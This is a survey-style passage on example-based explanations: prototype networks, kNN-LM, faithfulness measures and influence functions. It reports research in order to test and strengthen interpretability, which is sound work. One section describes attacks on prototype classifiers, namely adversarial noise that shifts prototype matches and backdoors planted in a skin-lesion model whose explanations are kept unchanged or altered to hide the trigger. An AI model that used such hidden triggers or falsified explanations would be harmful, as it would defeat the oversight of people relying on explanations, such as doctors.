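A model can also have prototypes that are not the nearest prototype to any training image. Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023) call these "ghosted" in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*. They tested a version of ProtoPNet that compares whole images. On handwritten digits, with five prototypes for each of the ten classes, 61% of the prototypes were ghosted, or about 30 of the 50.

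Their alternative, KMEx, converts a trained classifier without retraining it:

1. Run *k*-means on the embeddings of each class's training images, and use the cluster centres as prototypes.
2. Discard the network's final classifier, and give each new input the class of its nearest prototype.

The table shows accuracy on five of the seven data sets, with the share of ProtoPNet's prototypes that were ghosted.

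| Data set | Ordinary ResNet34 | KMEx | ProtoPNet | Ghosted in ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 61.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 92.6% | 92.4% | 94.4% | 49.0% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 85.6% | 85.3% | 84.9% | 16.5% |
| Larger photographs (STL-10) | 91.8% | 91.9% | 88.1% | 22.1% |
| Celebrities, male or female (CelebA) | 98.5% | 98.3% | 98.1% | 69.5% |

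KMEx had no ghosted prototypes, meaning ones that are never the nearest to any training image. But this is nearly guaranteed, because *k*-means places each centre in the middle of a group of training images. Ghosting matters less in ProtoPNet, which adds up the similarities to all its prototypes. A prototype that is always the second nearest counts as ghosted, although it may contribute almost as much as the nearest. In KMEx only the nearest prototype decides, so a ghosted one would have no effect on the predictions for the training images.

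Like the wrapper boxes described earlier, KMEx produces a new model and does not explain the old one, as Gautam and colleagues point out. Its prototypes are averages, so the software displays the training image closest to each. In a KMEx prediction, the input is closest to the centre of the group that the displayed image represents, but it may not be closest to the image itself.

### Comparing with real images

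SIC, which Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025), in *SIC*, introduced, also uses *k*-means but keeps real images in the computation. After each pass through the training data, the software clusters the embeddings of each class and replaces each centre with the embedding of the nearest training image. The score for class *c* is

μ_c = *b* + Σ_i sim(*f*, *v*_i) / τ

where *f* is the input's embedding, the *v*_i are the embeddings of the chosen images of that class, and *b* and τ are constants. The embeddings contain no negative numbers, so similarity to an image of a class can only raise that class's score.

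An earlier design converted distances to all the examples into shares that add up to 1. Wolf and colleagues object that this always makes some example appear similar, even if the input is nonsense. SIC's similarities have no fixed total, so an unfamiliar input can score low for every class.

SIC also shows which pixels mattered, using a type of network called B-cos. In such a network, each layer's response to an input *x* depends on how well *x* lines up with the layer's weights:

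‖*x*‖ × |cos(*x*, *w*)|^B

The response keeps the sign of the cosine. With *B* = 2, a cosine of 0.9 counts as 0.81 and a cosine of 0.3 as 0.09. For a given input, all the layers combine into a single matrix, which the software can use to calculate how much each pixel added to a score. ProtoPNet, by contrast, can only enlarge its 7 × 7 grid to the size of the photograph.

These pixel maps can reveal errors in what an example stands for. In one photograph, SIC only just detected a cat. The maps for its stored cats emphasised the eyes, and the new photograph showed only one of the cat's eyes. The photograph also contained a person, and two ceiling lights contributed strongly in one of the stored images for "person". Wolf and colleagues suggest that the model had mistaken the lights for eyes.

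SIC was slightly more accurate than ordinary networks at finding objects in everyday photographs, but 0.65 points less accurate on chest X-rays and 3.7 points less accurate on dog breeds. On FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds whose parts researchers can remove one at a time, it beat ProtoPNet on eight of nine measures of explanation quality. It scored only 0.72 on correctness, which measures whether removing the parts that an explanation ranks highest lowers the prediction most.

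#### One vote per feature

COMiX, the method that Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues (2025), in *COMiX*, describe, also uses a B-cos network but compares one feature at a time:

1. Find the training image whose whole embedding is nearest to the input's, and take its label as a first guess.
2. Select the few features that are most informative about that class.
3. For each selected feature, find the training images with the closest value for that feature alone.
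4. Let each of these images vote with its label. The most common label is the prediction.

The display pairs regions of the input with regions of the training images that voted. For one photograph of a Bombay cat, the images that voted were seven Bombay cats and one boxer dog, and the display included the dog.

This display leaves out step 1, even though that step determines which features vote. If the first guess is "Bombay cat", only features that are informative about Bombay cats vote. Sivaprasad and colleagues prove that two inputs with the same explanation must get the same prediction, but their proof assumes that every vote agrees with the first guess, which is not true for the boxer dog.

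The votes also reduce accuracy. COMiX classified 74.1% of birds correctly, compared with 79.6% for an ordinary network of similar design. A plain vote among the three nearest training images, using the same B-cos embeddings, got 79.0% and beat COMiX on five of the six data sets. A feature is a single number, and images of quite different things can have the same value.

Sivaprasad and colleagues also measured how the prediction changed as they added pixels in order of importance. COMiX scored 0.74 on this test, and the best heat-map method scored 0.49. When they removed pixels instead, COMiX did slightly worse than the heat maps (0.121 against 0.110, where lower is better). The evidence that COMiX gives more faithful explanations is therefore mixed.

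### A language model that looks up its neighbours

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) introduced *k*NN-LM, which combines an ordinary language model with a nearest-neighbour search over the model's training text.

To build it, they ran the trained model once over 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each token, they stored the model's internal vector for the preceding text, together with the token that came next. When the combined model predicts a new token, it computes the vector for the current text and retrieves the 1,024 stored vectors nearest to it. Each retrieved case supports the token that followed it:

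*p*_kNN(*y*) = Σ_{i: w_i = y} exp(−*d*_i) / Σ_i exp(−*d*_i)

Here *w*_i is the stored next token and *d*_i is the squared distance. A neighbour that is closer by one unit of *d* gets about 2.7 times the weight. The final probability mixes the neighbours' prediction with the network's:

*p*(*y*) = λ *p*_kNN(*y*) + (1 − λ) *p*_LM(*y*)

On Wikipedia, a λ of 0.25 worked best. Perplexity fell from 18.65 to 16.12 without further training. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain, so lower is better.)

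One test passage described a New Zealand rugby team's tour and ended with "Having made a significant impact on the", and the next word was "development". The network gave that word a probability of 0.124 and the neighbours gave it 0.998, so the combined probability was 0.25 × 0.998 + 0.75 × 0.124 ≈ 0.34. Nearly all of the neighbours' probability came from one stored passage about the same team's captain, which was also followed by "development". That passage therefore supplied about 73% of the final probability.

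#### What the neighbours explain

When the model itself decides by comparing with examples, pointing to a stored passage gives a stronger explanation than any post hoc method in the earlier sections, because the passage is a term in the formula for the prediction. Anyone can delete it from the store and see the prediction change without retraining the model.

But with λ at 0.25, the neighbours can add at most 0.25 to a token's probability. The rest comes from an ordinary network, and the neighbours don't show how it works. The network was also trained on the rugby passage, so deleting the passage from the store would not remove its effect on the weights.

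Khandelwal and colleagues also trained a network on 100 million tokens and gave it a store of about 3 billion, most of which were not in its training data. With this store, its perplexity was 13.73, better than the 15.17 of a network trained on all 3 billion. A stored example that the network was not trained on can affect a prediction only by being retrieved, so its share of the formula is its entire effect.

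A short list of neighbours can also mislead. In a passage about a mushroom, the four neighbours shown had probabilities of 0.031, 0.029, 0.028 and 0.018, and each was followed by a different word. The nearest was followed by the correct word, "develops", but about 97% of the neighbours' total weight went to other words. Showing only the nearest passage would make the prediction look far better supported than it was.

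The improvement in perplexity does not prove that the neighbours' content caused it. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that combining predictions from two internal vectors of the same network recovered 55% of the gain without retrieval. An approximate search, which can miss some of the true nearest neighbours, also worked better than an exact one. The neighbours contributed to the prediction as the formula states, but part of the benefit came from using a second internal vector.

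The choice of vector matters here too. Perplexity on the validation text was 16.06 with the vector that enters the last processing block and 17.07 with the one that leaves it. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that the later vector is more specialised for predicting the next word and represents the preceding text less well.

*TokenShapley* (2025) builds the same kind of store for attribution. It uses the store to apply KNN-Shapley to the tokens that a language model generates. KNN-Shapley divides the credit for a nearest-neighbour prediction among the stored cases.

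### Prototypes for text

A direct copy of ProtoPNet would not suit a language model, because its final layer would need a separate weight for every pair of prototype and token. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, avoid this in PRISM, a family of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. PRISM's prototypes are vectors in the same latent space as the network's final vector *z*. The model selects the few prototypes *p*_i with the highest positive cosine similarity *a*_i to *z*, and splits *z* into two parts:

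*z* = Σ *a*_i *p*_i + *r*

The residual *r* is whatever the prototypes fail to account for. The output layer *W* is linear, so the scores for the next token split in the same way:

*Wz* = Σ *a*_i *Wp*_i + *Wr*

Suppose *z* is (0.8, 0.6), the only selected prototype is (1, 0), and a token's score is the first coordinate of *z* plus twice the second. The similarity is 0.8, so the prototype's part is (0.8, 0) and the residual is (0, 0.6). The token's score is 2.0, of which the prototype contributes 0.8 and the residual 1.2. An explanation that showed only the prototype would omit 60% of the score.

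The training loss penalises large residuals. It also pulls each prototype towards a real token's vector and each token's vector towards a prototype. In the larger models, the average similarity between a prototype and its closest real token vector was between 0.94 and 1.00. Unlike ProtoPNet, Ley and colleagues' method does not project the prototypes onto training cases, because a stored passage has only one next token and a prototype should represent the range of tokens that could follow similar passages.

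PRISM's average accuracy on standard tests was at most 2.5 points below that of matching ordinary models. Ley and colleagues removed unwanted behaviours by suppressing selected prototypes, without retraining the model or measurably reducing the quality of its text.

That intervention is better evidence than the decomposition. Because *r* is defined as the remainder, the two sides of the equation are equal whatever the prototypes are. Software could compute *Wz* without using the prototypes, whereas ProtoPNet needs its prototypes to compute its output. In PRISM, the prototypes matter mainly because training shaped the network around them. Ley and colleagues also added prototypes to an already trained network, and found that the structure was cleaner when the network and prototypes were trained together from the start.

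*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that PRISM and similar designs are still much smaller than its model, Steerling, which bases its explanations on more than 100,000 concepts instead of examples.

Some models with "prototype" in their name do not explain by example. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens, with 32 learned vectors per layer, called prototypes. Each one controls a channel that carries information forward through the text, and some come to correspond to a concept such as "woman". None of them stands for a stored passage that the software could show a user. In the largest test, the model's perplexity was 29.5, compared with 25.8 for a standard design trained on the same text.

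## When do similar examples misrepresent the model?

A similar example should look relevant to the person who sees it and reflect what the model relied on. These aims conflict when the model relies on something people would ignore.

Suppose a network checks photographs of skin marks for cancer and has wrongly learned to treat a ruler beside the mark as a sign of cancer, because doctors tend to measure the marks that worry them. For a new photograph with a ruler, the nearest training images in the last hidden layer show rulers beside marks of many shapes and colours. A dermatologist would not find the marks similar. If the designer instead picks images whose marks resemble the new one, the dermatologist will find the display convincing but won't learn from it that the network relies on the ruler.

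The choice of layer, filter and neighbourhood size can each shift the display towards one aim or the other:

- **Layer.** An early layer returns images that look right but, as the tests by Hanawa and colleagues suggest, depend less on what the network learned. The last hidden layer returns the rulers.
- **Filter.** Keeping only images labelled "cancer" removes harmless marks photographed with rulers, which are the images most likely to expose the error.
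- **Neighbourhood size.** With one neighbour, the ruler looks like a coincidence. With ten, it is the only thing they all share, but the reader has to compare ten images to notice it.

Sivaprasad and colleagues found a related trade-off when they varied how many neighbours and features COMiX uses. COMiX performed worse when its explanations were shorter.

When a classifier predicts by a vote among neighbours, those neighbours explain the prediction faithfully, but *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) notes that in high-dimensional data they may be too complex for a person to interpret directly. It instead uses abductive explanations, which list features that are enough on their own to guarantee the prediction.

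When a model relies on the features people look at, its nearest examples both look right and are faithful to the model. This would be the case if the network had learned to judge marks by their shape and colour. However, the display alone can't confirm this, because ten photographs that share a shape may also share a ruler, and the network could be relying on either.

Naming what puzzling neighbours share is one way to make sense of them. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* describes a test that suppresses one concept in an image's internal representation and measures how much the image's similarity to another falls. If suppressing "ruler" greatly reduced the similarity, the dermatologist would know why the network grouped the photographs.

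### Noise that moves a bird's head

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested how closely the similarity scores of ProtoPNet, the patch-matching bird classifier described earlier, match human judgement. They argue that people can understand its explanations only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. They designed two experiments to break this match, one in each direction.

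The "head on stomach" experiment started with correctly classified photographs in which a prototype of a bird's head matched the head. The next step was to search for noise that would lower the match at the head and raise it somewhere else, such as the stomach. The search took 40 small steps, each in the direction that most helped, and never changed a pixel value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The altered photographs looked the same to people and the predicted species stayed correct, but the head prototype now matched the stomach. In one example, the match was stronger than it had been at the head.

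On 200 correctly classified photographs, the noise succeeded 99.5% of the time with one image network (ResNet-18) and 93.0% with another (ResNet-34). But it counted as successful if any one of the five best-matching prototypes matched another patch better than its original one, so even a small shift could count, not only a jump from head to stomach.

In the other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues applied JPEG compression, which leaves faint marks in an image, to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species. They then compared compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photographs. People can barely tell the two versions apart, but in the examples shown, the score of the best-matching prototype dropped sharply without compression, and other prototypes often moved into the top ranks.

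The networks had learned to use compression as a clue to the species. With ResNet-18, accuracy was 80.2% when the test images had the same pattern of compression as the training images and 44.8% when no test images were compressed. The matching patches on display did not reveal this clue. The same thing could happen without an attacker if, for example, a hospital's images of one disease mostly came from one scanner.

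#### What the defences cost

Adversarial training, which adds deliberately harmful noise to the training images, made the head-on-stomach attack much less successful but also made the classifier much worse.

| Network | Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Success of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ordinary | 75.8% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | adversarial | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | ordinary | 79.6% | 93.0% |
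| ResNet-34 | adversarial | 58.8% | 27.0% |

Compressing training images at random, whatever their species, made the similarity scores steadier under compression, though not completely stable. Accuracy on uncompressed photographs was between 76.3% and 77.7% for three networks, at most 1.9 percentage points below ordinary training. On the test set with compressed species, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 80.2% to 74.7%, presumably because the network could no longer use compression to identify the species. Random compression therefore reduces accuracy on uncompressed photographs only slightly, but it protects only against a disturbance that the developer has anticipated.

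All these results come from one type of model and one set of bird photographs, and the noise attack needs full access to the network. Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution but don't dispute that prototypes are often useful.

A newer defence, in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026), limits the embedding's movement to at most *L* times the change in the input. The paper proves that if moving the embedding by up to ε cannot change the prediction, then changing the input by up to ε/*L* cannot either. For example, suppose an embedding is 3 units from the nearest prototype of its own class and 5 from the nearest prototype of any other class. It can move almost 1 unit without another class becoming nearer. If *L* is 2, the image can therefore change by almost 0.5 without changing the prediction, but if *L* is 100, it can change by only about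 0.01.

To keep *L* small, Khan and colleagues add random noise to training images and penalise the network whenever the embedding moves too far. This takes less computation than adversarial training, which has to search for the worst noise. Under a strong attack on handwritten digits, their model stayed about 53% accurate, while the accuracy of networks without the penalty collapsed. Random samples can miss the worst case, so they describe this robustness as measured rather than guaranteed.

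A small *L* ensures that nearly identical images get similar embeddings, the property that both of Hoffmann's experiments undermined, but images with similar embeddings may still look different. For example, a network that gave every image the same embedding would have an *L* of zero, and every stored case would be an equally near neighbour. Training for robustness may still help indirectly, since Khan and colleagues cite earlier findings that robust networks learn features closer to those people perceive.

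### Birds explained by cars

*Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) shows that image patches can be close in latent space but look very different. Baniecki and Biecek used ProtoViT, a newer model that, like ProtoPNet, normally projects its prototypes onto training patches. They replaced the prototypes with patches from photographs of cars, choosing patches whose embeddings were close to the original prototypes. The model still identified bird species with 85% accuracy.

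An explanation from this model would pair part of a bird with part of a car and give a similarity score. It would be faithful to the computation, because the model does use that score, but almost useless to a reader. If the prototypes came from birds, a match could be just as arbitrary without anyone noticing, because people who expect a likeness tend to find one. Baniecki and Biecek call this visual confirmation bias. They also warn that even the car patches might be hard to spot if the display showed only small crops.

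They also attacked PIP-Net, another prototype model, which they had trained to separate benign from malignant skin marks. An attacker who can influence the training can plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that changes the prediction whenever it appears in an image. In a simple attack, one of the prototypes highlights the pattern, so a careful user might notice it. In a disguised attack, the prediction changes but the explanation stays the same. A third version, the "red herring", also alters the explanation to draw attention away from the pattern.

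The highlighted location can also mislead, because a patch's embedding may depend on pixels outside the patch. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura et al., 2023) measures this by altering only the pixels outside the highlighted box, choosing changes that weaken the match as much as possible. In one illustrated case the similarity score fell by 75%, whereas it would have stayed the same if only the pixels inside the box mattered. The paper's remedy is to run each training image through the network twice, masking the area outside the box the second time, and to penalise any difference between the two similarity maps.

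### Do inputs with the same example get the same prediction?

If a prototype explains a prediction, other inputs with the same prototype should get the same prediction. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, turn this idea into two measures, consistency and sufficiency. Let *f*(*x*) be the prediction for an input *x* and *e*(*x*) its explanation. The consistency at *x* is

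*m*ᶜ(*x*) = Pr(*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) | *e*(*x*′) = *e*(*x*))

where *x*′ is a random input from the data on which people use the model. In words, it is the share of inputs with the same explanation that also have the same prediction.

Suppose one prototype explains 100 inputs, and the model predicts A for 90 of them and B for the other 10. The consistency is 0.9 for each input predicted A and 0.1 for each input predicted B, so the average is (90 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1)/100 = 0.82. This is lower than the reader's accuracy would be if they guessed that the model predicts A whenever they saw this prototype, which is 90%.

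Sufficiency covers every input to which the explanation applies, even if the system would explain some of them differently:

*m*ˢ(*x*) = Pr(*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) | *e*(*x*) applies to *x*′)

Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels a photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra. Any other photograph with a zebra should then get the same label, even if the explanation for that photograph mentions a baobab tree.

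#### Nearest prototype or within a threshold

A user can easily see whether a photograph contains a zebra, but needs a rule to decide whether a prototype applies to it. One rule is that a prototype applies to every input that is closer to it than to any other prototype. Under this rule, sufficiency equals consistency for a system that always shows the nearest prototype, so the average in the example is again 0.82. A user can't check whether a prototype applies to an input under this rule without access to all the other prototypes.

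Alternatively, a prototype can apply to every input within a distance τ. This takes only one measurement to check, but the region within τ can include inputs that are nearer to another prototype. Suppose 80 of the 100 inputs lie within τ, 78 predicted A and 2 predicted B. Another 20 inputs, all predicted B, also lie within τ but are explained by another prototype. The prototype now applies to 78 inputs predicted A and 22 predicted B. Sufficiency is 0.78 for an input predicted A and 0.22 for one predicted B, and the average over the original 100 inputs is 0.72.

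The usual filter, which shows only prototypes with the predicted label, can make consistency meaningless. Any two inputs that share a prototype then have the same prediction, so consistency is exactly 1, even though the network and its latent space have not changed. Sufficiency with a threshold still reveals the mixed predictions, because the network predicts B for 22 of the 100 inputs within τ.

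Consistency is also hard to estimate when explanations rarely repeat. A list of ten nearest neighbours may be different for every input, which leaves nothing to compare. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if all explanations are distinct, no finite sample is enough to distinguish a system with perfect scores from one that scores 0.5. Their estimator gives 0 in this case. Even when explanations do repeat, the estimate may require many test cases. For a decision tree with 2,048 possible explanations, it took 4,300 cases to reach 0.9, although the true value was 1. Consistency is much easier to check with a small set of prototypes.

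Both measures also depend on the data. When Dasgupta and colleagues divided census records into two populations with different shares of high earners, the consistency of all four explanation methods they tried differed between the two. A hospital therefore can't assume that a score measured on another hospital's patients applies to its own.

### How many prototypes guarantee a prediction?

ProtoPNet adds up the scores of all its prototypes but shows only the best matches. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) points out that two inputs can have the same best matches and still get different predictions. Its example is a small model that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins.

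| Prototype | Match in the photograph | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

Multiplying each match score by its weights and adding the results gives 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the model predicts royal. If the display shows only the best match, the explanation is that the bird has a royal penguin's beak. In another photograph, the emperor's beak might score 6 and its neck patch 7, with the other scores unchanged. The totals are then 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the prediction changes to emperor, even though the best match is still the royal's beak at 8.

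An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about an input's embedding that guarantees the prediction. Any other input for which the same facts hold must get the same class. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Show the best-matching prototype and its score.
2. Assume that every hidden prototype scores somewhere between 0 and the lowest score shown.
3. Give each hidden prototype whichever score in that range most favours a rival class.
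4. If the predicted class still wins against every rival, stop. Otherwise, show the next prototype and repeat from step 2.

For the original photograph, showing only the royal's beak does not guarantee the prediction, because the hidden prototypes could score up to 8, which would give emperor 216 and royal 120. The next best match is the emperor's neck patch, with a score of 3. Once it is shown too, the remaining prototypes can score at most 3, and the worst case is 81 for emperor and 95 for royal, so two prototypes guarantee the prediction. The neck patch is evidence against the prediction, but the guarantee needs it because its score limits those of the hidden prototypes.

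Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on seven data sets, starting with ten prototypes per class, and counted how many prototypes this procedure had to show.

| Data set | Prototypes at the start | Average needed | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | none sampled |
| Car models | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
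| Cat and dog breeds | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Bird species | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

Only the digits needed fewer than ten prototypes on average for a guarantee. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual explanations are misleading. That may be too strong, since the procedure allows for every combination of hidden scores, including some that perhaps no real photograph could produce. A top-ten list without a guarantee may still identify the class most of the time. On the bird data, however, a reader has to choose between a guarantee and a usable display, because nobody could read an explanation with 239 prototypes.

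On every data set where the model made wrong predictions, explaining them took more prototypes than explaining correct ones. Soria and colleagues suggest that an explanation with many prototypes could serve as a warning that the model is unsure.

Geometry can rule out some impossible combinations. If a patch is 1 unit from one prototype, and that prototype is 5 units from a second, the patch must be between 4 and 6 units from the second. With these limits, the guarantee for small photographs in ten classes needed an average of 8.7 distances instead of 41.4 prototypes. On the birds it needed 10,653 distances between patches and prototypes, and all 98,000 for wrong predictions.

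Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extend the method to models that measure similarity in other ways. For the simple procedure on the bird data, the average number of prototypes was:

| Model | Accuracy | Prototypes needed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 81.4% | 95 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 |

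PIP-Net does well partly because its weights are never negative and most are zero, so a hidden prototype can rarely raise a rival class's score. On flowers and pets, though, even its shortest type of guarantee needed 103 and 30 prototypes on average. The models also start with different numbers of prototypes, and results vary widely between photographs, with TesNet's average of 58 having a standard deviation of 156. The geometric versions ran out of time on the birds for both TesNet and the Gaussian model.

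TesNet was the most accurate of the five and needed far fewer prototypes than ProtoPNet, so a model can have shorter guarantees without being less accurate. But a guarantee covers only the link between scores and class. The procedure could also produce one for the model with car prototypes, even though the explanation would still show the reader cars.

### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

*From Confusion to Clarity* (2025), which presents a framework for evaluating prototypes, treats prototypes built into a model as reflecting its behaviour exactly, apart from any error in turning them back into viewable data. ProtoPNet's explanations would be faithful by that standard, because its prototypes are real patches that enter the calculation. However, most of these explanations do not meet the standard of Soria and colleagues, because they omit prototypes that could change the predicted class.

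Measures for other kinds of explanation conflict in the same way. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, studied explanations that score or select the input features that mattered most. They rewrote eight measures of faithfulness in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

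They then proved that three of these measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. In their example, a model gives an input with four features a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three explanations, each assigning an importance to every feature. Bold marks the best result on each measure.

| Importance of the four features | Error in predicting the four falls (lower is better) | Fall when only the top two features remain (lower is better) | Fall after removing the top two features (higher is better) |
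|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. The one that perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature comes last on the other two measures, because features can matter in combination. The measure in the middle column is also called sufficiency, but it is a fall in score, whereas Dasgupta and colleagues define sufficiency as a probability.

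Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of the three measures is a faulty version of the others. A faithful explanation must be accurate, but a list of important features is ambiguous. It could mean that the prediction depends on those features, or that those features are enough to support it. They recommend first deciding what the explanation should claim, based on its purpose. Their main example is the notice that a US lender must send after refusing credit, which has to state the principal reasons. The notice should help applicants find errors and improve their applications, so the researchers favour comparing an applicant with someone who only just qualified rather than with an ideal borrower.

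The same ambiguity arises in explanations by example, which their analysis does not cover. A prototype shown beside a prediction could mean that its embedding is close to the input's, that the prototype is enough to determine the class, or that the prediction would change without it. The car prototypes are close in this sense, but the royal penguin's beak does not guarantee the class. For the skin photographs, a developer looking for errors needs the images closest in the last hidden layer, including those with rulers, even if a dermatologist would find them baffling.

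## Are the nearest examples the ones that caused the prediction?

A developer who learns that a skin-cancer classifier relies on rulers will want to know which training photographs caused this. The nearest photographs in latent space are obvious suspects. The direct test is to delete them, train the network again and see whether the prediction changes. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, define the influence of training document *j* on query *i* in this way:

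*I*(*i*, *j*) = ‖*f*_i(θ) − *f*_i(θ_−j)‖

Here *f*_i(θ) is the model's response to the query, θ stands for the trained weights, and θ_−j for the weights that training would produce without document *j*.

A near neighbour can have no influence on a prediction. Suppose each house's embedding is a single number, and a model predicts prices by fitting a straight line to these numbers. Houses A and B are identical, with embeddings of 1 and prices of £200,000. House C has an embedding of 5 and sold for £600,000. The line through all three gives a new house with an embedding of 2 a value of £300,000. A is one of the new house's two nearest neighbours, but removing A and refitting the model would not change this value, because B and C determine the same line.

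| Houses removed before refitting | Value of the new house | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A | £300,000 | none |
| C | £200,000 | −£100,000 |
| A and B | £600,000 | +£300,000 |

No case is nearer to the new house than A, but removing A doesn't change the predicted value because its duplicate, B, keeps the fitted line in place. C is three times as far away, yet removing it changes the value by a third. Removing A and B together would change the value a great deal, so a test that removes one case at a time would miss their effect.

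### Estimating influence without retraining

Retraining a large network once for every training case would take far too long. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result from the trained model. The reasoning has three steps:

1. At the end of training, the loss gradients of the *n* training cases add up to zero, so the weights stop moving.
2. Removing case *z* upsets this balance, and the weights shift by about *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*)/*n*. *H* is the Hessian, a matrix that records how quickly the average gradient changes as the weights move.
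3. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the query's loss gives the estimated change in that loss.

Without the constant 1/*n*, the score for training case *z* and query *z*′ is

*I*(*z*, *z*′) = ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

A positive score means that removing the case would raise the loss on the query, so the case helps the prediction.

The Hessian can reverse a ranking based on gradient dot products. Suppose a model has two weights and the query's gradient is (1, 1). Case P has the gradient (1, 0) and case Q has (0, 0.2), so their dot products with the query's gradient are 1 and 0.2. If the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, P's influence is 1/10 = 0.1 and Q's is 0.2/0.1 = 2. P has less influence because the loss over the whole training set rises steeply when the first weight changes, so removing P hardly moves that weight.

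TracIn, a method from 2020, skips the Hessian and follows the model through training instead. It uses copies of the weights θ_t saved along the way, together with the learning rate η_t, which sets the size of each training step:

TracIn(*z*, *z*′) = Σ_t η_t ∇*L*(*z*; θ_t) · ∇*L*(*z*′; θ_t)

Each dot product estimates the effect of one training step. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the dot products at two saved copies of the model are 4 and 1, the score is 0.1 × (4 + 1) = 0.5.

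Neither method gives the right answer for the houses. The line passes through all three points, so every training gradient is zero and influence functions give every house a score of zero. They miss C because they measure only the effect of slightly reducing its weight, and the line still passes through C as long as C has any weight. TracIn would probably credit all three houses for their effect earlier in training, including A, which the model doesn't need.

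Influence functions can also give scores at or near zero. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) splits the influence function into a similarity term multiplied by two loss terms, one for the training case and one for the query. A training photograph nearly identical to the query therefore scores close to zero if the network already classifies it well, like the typical cat in the representer-point example. A low loss on the query can have the same effect. In an artificial example with a wide gap between two classes, Yeh and colleagues found that influence functions returned exactly zero for every training point.

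Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) list further problems in *Under the Influence*. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train large networks that far. The standard corrections change what the formula estimates. Even exact retraining gives results that vary with random factors such as the order of the data. An influence score is therefore an estimate that needs checking, and experiments that retrain the model are stronger evidence.

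### Removing ExamplE's examples

ExamplE finds known facts similar to a given fact by pairing neighbours of that fact's subject and object. *Explaining Link Predictions in Knowledge Graph Embedding Models with Influential Examples* calls these similar facts "influential examples", and its abstract says that the method outperforms baselines on two data sets. The removal tests give much weaker support than the abstract suggests.

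For each graph, Janik and Costabello chose one target triple, the test fact that TransE gave the highest probability, excluding facts that link an entity to itself. They removed its examples from the training data, retrained the model and measured how much the target's probability fell. For comparison, they removed random facts with the same predicate. The table gives the fall in percentage points when they removed the full set of examples. A negative number means the probability rose. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

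| Epochs | FB15k-237, ExamplE | FB15k-237, random | WN18RR, ExamplE | WN18RR, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 | 14.6 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | −0.1 |
| 30 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On FB15k-237, removing random facts did more than twice as much damage as removing the examples. ExamplE did better on WN18RR, but the largest fall was 3.5 points. By 50 epochs there was almost no effect on either graph, and the training settings allowed up to 4,000 epochs. Each graph had only one target, so even the larger differences could be due to chance.

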